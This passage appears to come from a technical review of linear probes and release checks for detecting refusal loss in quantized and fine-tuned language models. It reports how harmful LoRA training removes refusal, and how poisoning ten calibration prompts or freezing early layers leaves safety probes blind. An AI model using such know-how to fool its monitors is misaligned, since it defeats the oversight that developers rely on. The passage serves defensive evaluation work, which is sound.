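A change in the probe's reading does not mean that the model has become less safe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on Alpaca and, separately, on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. In the worst layer, the probe's false-alarm rate rose to 1.6 times its target after Alpaca and 21.3 times after PKU-SafeRLHF. They ran each fine-tuning only once.

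Tsatsos (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with XSTest prompts and applied them to each model's chat version and to a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions for unrelated properties rotated about as far in the distilled models, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

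The thresholds transferred badly between prompt collections, even when the model stayed the same. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent in the distilled ones.

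### Probes on models that no longer refuse

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* measured whether models refused, which those studies did not. It used LoRA training on 100 harmful examples to remove refusal from six chat models. The models refused 91 to 100 per cent of AdvBench requests before the training and at most 6 per cent after it.

The researchers fitted probes at four depths in each original model. Across 72 combinations of model, depth and training seed, the frozen probes still had an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. But at the old threshold, accuracy was 0.60 or less in 49 of the 72 combinations; guessing would give 0.50. Accuracy tended to be lower where the scores had moved further (rank correlation −0.80). At one depth in Tulu-3-8B, accuracy was 0.33 on a set with twice as many harmful as harmless prompts, the same as if the probe had flagged nothing.

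### Resetting the threshold

The obvious fix is to run harmless prompts through the new model and move the threshold until the probe flags the intended share of them. This needs no harmful prompts or new labels. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine comparisons that started from a base model, and the false-alarm rate returned to within 4 per cent of its target.

Resetting the probe did not always restore detection. For the Mistral-7B update in the first row of the table, the reset probe flagged 35.1 per cent of harmful prompts, down from 39.6 per cent before the update. The stored prompts also have to be protected from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that score very high, the new threshold was above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe flagged at most 1.7 per cent of harmful ones.

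Resetting the threshold helped less in the models that had lost refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with separate prompts for fitting the probe, setting the threshold and testing. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, rose from 0.602 to 0.713. False alarms were at 4 to 9 per cent, so the probe still missed about half of the harmful prompts. In a copy trained on harmless data, resetting the threshold lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 points.

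None of this made the models refuse again. A new threshold changes what the probe flags, and the model answers as it did before.

### Flagging a request and predicting a refusal

A company can use a probe as a guard that blocks harmful requests before the model answers them. The guard needs low error rates at its threshold, but it can work well even if the model never refuses. A release check, however, tests whether the model itself refuses.

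A probe's success at detecting harmful prompts is little evidence that the model will refuse them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* also fitted new probes on three base models without safety training. Their AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944, close to the 0.946 to 0.976 in the corresponding chat models. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission which found that a frozen harm probe can keep its AUROC after compression even though the model no longer refuses reliably.

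The two readings are more informative together. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) combines a harmfulness reading with a refusal reading and predicts the model's behaviour from the pair:

| Harmfulness reading | Low refusal reading | High refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Mismatch, with a risk of a harmful answer | Refusal of a harmful request |
| Low | Ordinary answer | Refusal of a harmless request |

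Cao and colleagues found this mismatch in copies whose refusal had weakened after harmless fine-tuning. A tester can use it to choose which requests to examine first.

A check that uses both readings can still miss an almost complete loss of refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* describes another experiment, which looked for the layers where harmful training does its damage. The researchers copied the original model's whole activation into the damaged model, one layer at a time, for the prompt and every generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying at layer 15 or any later layer restored most refusals. They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the harmful training. The model still refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests, and the earliest layer at which copying restored refusal moved to 27 or 28.

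Training could not change layers 0 to 17, so their activations on any prompt are identical to the original model's. A probe at layer 12, where the original procedure found the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B, would give a cosine of 1 and a retention of 1 even though the model refuses almost nothing. Probing a later layer might reveal this damage, but a tester wouldn't know in advance which layer to probe.

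In the same work, writing the original refusal direction back into the damaged layers of Llama-3.1-8B restored few refusals, whereas copying the whole activation restored most of them. At least in this model, harmful training damaged more than the signal along that direction, so losing that signal does not fully explain the loss of refusal. Copies trained on harmless data may differ.

### A procedure for one copy

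The evidence supports using internal readings to investigate a copy and using its answers to decide whether to release it. For a quantized copy, a check could run as follows.

1. **Fix the prompts and limits.** Choose plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests, including some that sound harmful. Fix the template, system prompt, sampling settings and judge, and decide how to count partial answers. Set the largest acceptable rise in harmful compliance and in over-refusal before seeing any results.
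2. **Run an 8-bit null.** Put an 8-bit copy through the whole check. Some of its answers will change, as they did in Kaya's tests, but the net shift should be close to zero. If it isn't, find out whether the format or the test set-up is responsible before testing the 4-bit copy.
3. **Take readings at both positions.** Apply the frozen probes at the request's last token and the template's last token, to harmful and harmless requests. Record the cosine, the retention and both error rates at the old threshold.
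4. **Run the paired behavioural tests.** Give the original and the copy the same requests. Count the changes in each direction, separately for harmful and harmless requests.
5. **Decide from the answers.** Fail the copy if harmful compliance rises by more than the limit and the rise is statistically significant. Pass it only if the whole 95 per cent interval lies below the limit. Otherwise, test more requests. Apply the same rule to over-refusal.

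The separate rule for passing matters because a small test will often find no significant change even in a bad copy. If *b* requests are newly answered and *c* newly refused out of *n*, the 95 per cent interval for the change is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If 5 per cent of answers change, half in each direction, 100 requests give an interval of ±4.4 percentage points and 400 give ±2.2. Testing against a limit of 3 points therefore takes about 400 requests, and more if a larger share of answers change.

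For a fine-tuned copy, repeated training runs with different seeds replace the 8-bit null. A tester with many copies can use a quick screen to decide which to test first, such as RTSI, the refusal-wording index that Banterhearts describes, but a copy that scores as low-risk should still get the behavioural test.

### An invented case

The following numbers are invented. A developer wants to release a 4-bit copy of a chat model and will accept a rise in harmful compliance of at most 3 percentage points. The test uses 400 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful. The original model complies with 24 of the harmful requests, or 6 per cent.

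| Result | 8-bit null | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests newly answered | 9 | 30 |
| Harmful requests newly refused | 8 | 10 |
| Change in harmful compliance (points) | +0.25 | +5.0 |
| 95% interval (points) | −1.8 to 2.3 | 1.9 to 8.1 |
| Exact McNemar p | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| Harmless requests newly refused | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless requests newly answered | 2 | 4 |
| Cosine with the original direction | 0.999 | 0.99 |
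| Retention, request's last token | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retention, template's last token | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The 4-bit copy answers 20 more of the 400 harmful requests than the original, raising harmful compliance from 6 to 11 per cent. Of the 40 requests whose outcome changed, the copy answers 30 that the original refused and refuses 10 that the original answered. McNemar's test treats these changes as tosses of a fair coin. The probability of ten or fewer heads in 40 tosses is 0.0011, which doubles to 0.0022 when equally uneven splits in the other direction are counted. The result would stay significant even if the developer had tested 20 copies, since the Bonferroni correction would lower the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.0025.

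The copy fails because the rise is above the limit and chance is a poor explanation for it. The test set-up is also an unlikely cause, since the 8-bit null used the same software, prompts and judge and showed almost no net shift.

This copy would have passed on the internal readings alone. They summarise all 400 harmful requests, and nine out of ten have the same outcome as before. The small loss of signal may have changed the outcome for requests close to the refusal boundary, or the cause may lie in the later layers or later in the answer. The developer can investigate this after failing the copy, since the 30 new answers are just as harmful whatever the cause.

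### When only the internal reading changes

Suppose another copy has a cosine of 0.60 and a retention of 0.50 at the template's last token, but newly answers 12 harmful requests and newly refuses 11 others. Harmful compliance rises by 0.25 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 2.6, and refusals of harmless requests stay the same. This copy passes under the rule above.

The low readings still justify further tests. The copy may now rely on another refusal direction, or the modification may have changed activations at that position without affecting refusal. The pruned Llama 2 copy still refused nearly everything when it used the chat template, even though its direction had a cosine of only 0.34 with the original's. But a low reading could also be an early sign of damage, since in Cao and colleagues' training runs it fell before harmful compliance had finished rising. The developer should test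 refusal harder, for example with new jailbreaks, answers with a prefilled opening, and repeated samples at a higher temperature. If the copy passes those tests too, the low cosine alone is not a good reason to reject it, because the change has no known effect on users.

In either case, a developer using a guard probe would have to measure its error rates on this copy and probably reset its threshold.

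### After a failure

The simplest remedy for a quantized copy is to use another format or more bits. Formats with the same number of bits can affect the same model differently, so changing the format may be enough without adding bits. In the invented case, the 8-bit copy has already passed the test on harmful requests, and the developer could release it if the users' devices have enough memory.

If LoRA training has damaged a copy, the developer can also try to repair it by editing the difference between its weights and the original weights. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* removed the two largest components of this difference from each adapted weight matrix. Across 12 harmful fine-tuning runs, this raised average refusal of AdvBench requests from 1 to 94 per cent, while the repaired models refused an average of only 0.8 per cent of safe XSTest prompts. But when Llama-3.1-8B was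 trained for eight passes through the data instead of three, the repair recovered only about a third of the original refusal rate.

Developers can also try to repair refusal while they quantize. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use this step to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. They fit a linear probe in every layer of the original chat model, then adjust the scaling and clipping used in 8-bit quantization of the fine-tuned model. For harmless requests, the method keeps each layer's output close to its previous value. For harmful requests, it minimises

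log(1 + e^(−s))

where *s* is the probe's score. This loss is 2.13 for a score of −2, which is on the harmless side, and 0.05 for a score of 3, so minimising it pushes harmful requests back to the harmful side. The table shows the results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca with some harmful examples mixed in. A lower harmful score, measured on AdvBench requests, is safer.

| Model and share of harmful examples | Harmful score | Task accuracy (%) |
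|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 40.4 → 7.9 | 48.0 → 47.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, 20% | 51.0 → 11.0 | 47.9 → 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 10% | 67.1 → 4.0 | 68.8 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10% | 60.4 → 5.8 | 74.3 → 72.8 |

The repair took about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. These comparisons don't show whether the repaired models also refuse more harmless requests, which is a likely side effect of pushing activations towards the harmful side. The repaired models were also quantized to 8 bits, while the damaged ones were unquantized, but ordinary 8-bit rounding usually changes refusal very little, so it probably doesn't explain reductions this large.

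Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, try to prevent damage from quantization itself. They round both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. Before rounding, they adjust the model to minimise

loss = D(chat, copy) − 0.75 · D(base, copy)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' token probabilities. The first term keeps the copy close to the chat model. The second pushes it away from the base model, and covers only the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most.

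The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5 after compression with the best existing 4-bit method and 60.1 with the new one. The gains over the best existing method were smaller for Llama-2-7B (48.9 to 49.7) and Qwen2-7B (66.5 to 66.8). SafetyBench is a weak test of refusal, since removing the refusal direction from a Llama model didn't change its score. Part of the 2.6-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B may also come from picking the best settings, because Wee and colleagues compared different settings on the same benchmark and model, with scores from 57.0 to 60.1. They also report better resistance to AdvBench attacks for Qwen2-7B, which is more relevant to a release check.

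After any remedy, the developer has to repeat the behavioural tests on the new copy with new requests. If a developer tries five formats on the same 400 requests and keeps the best, the choice will depend partly on luck. A repair such as Q-realign optimises the copy to score well on a set of probes, so a good score on those probes afterwards shows only that the optimisation worked. The developer has to check the copy's answers to find out whether it refuses.
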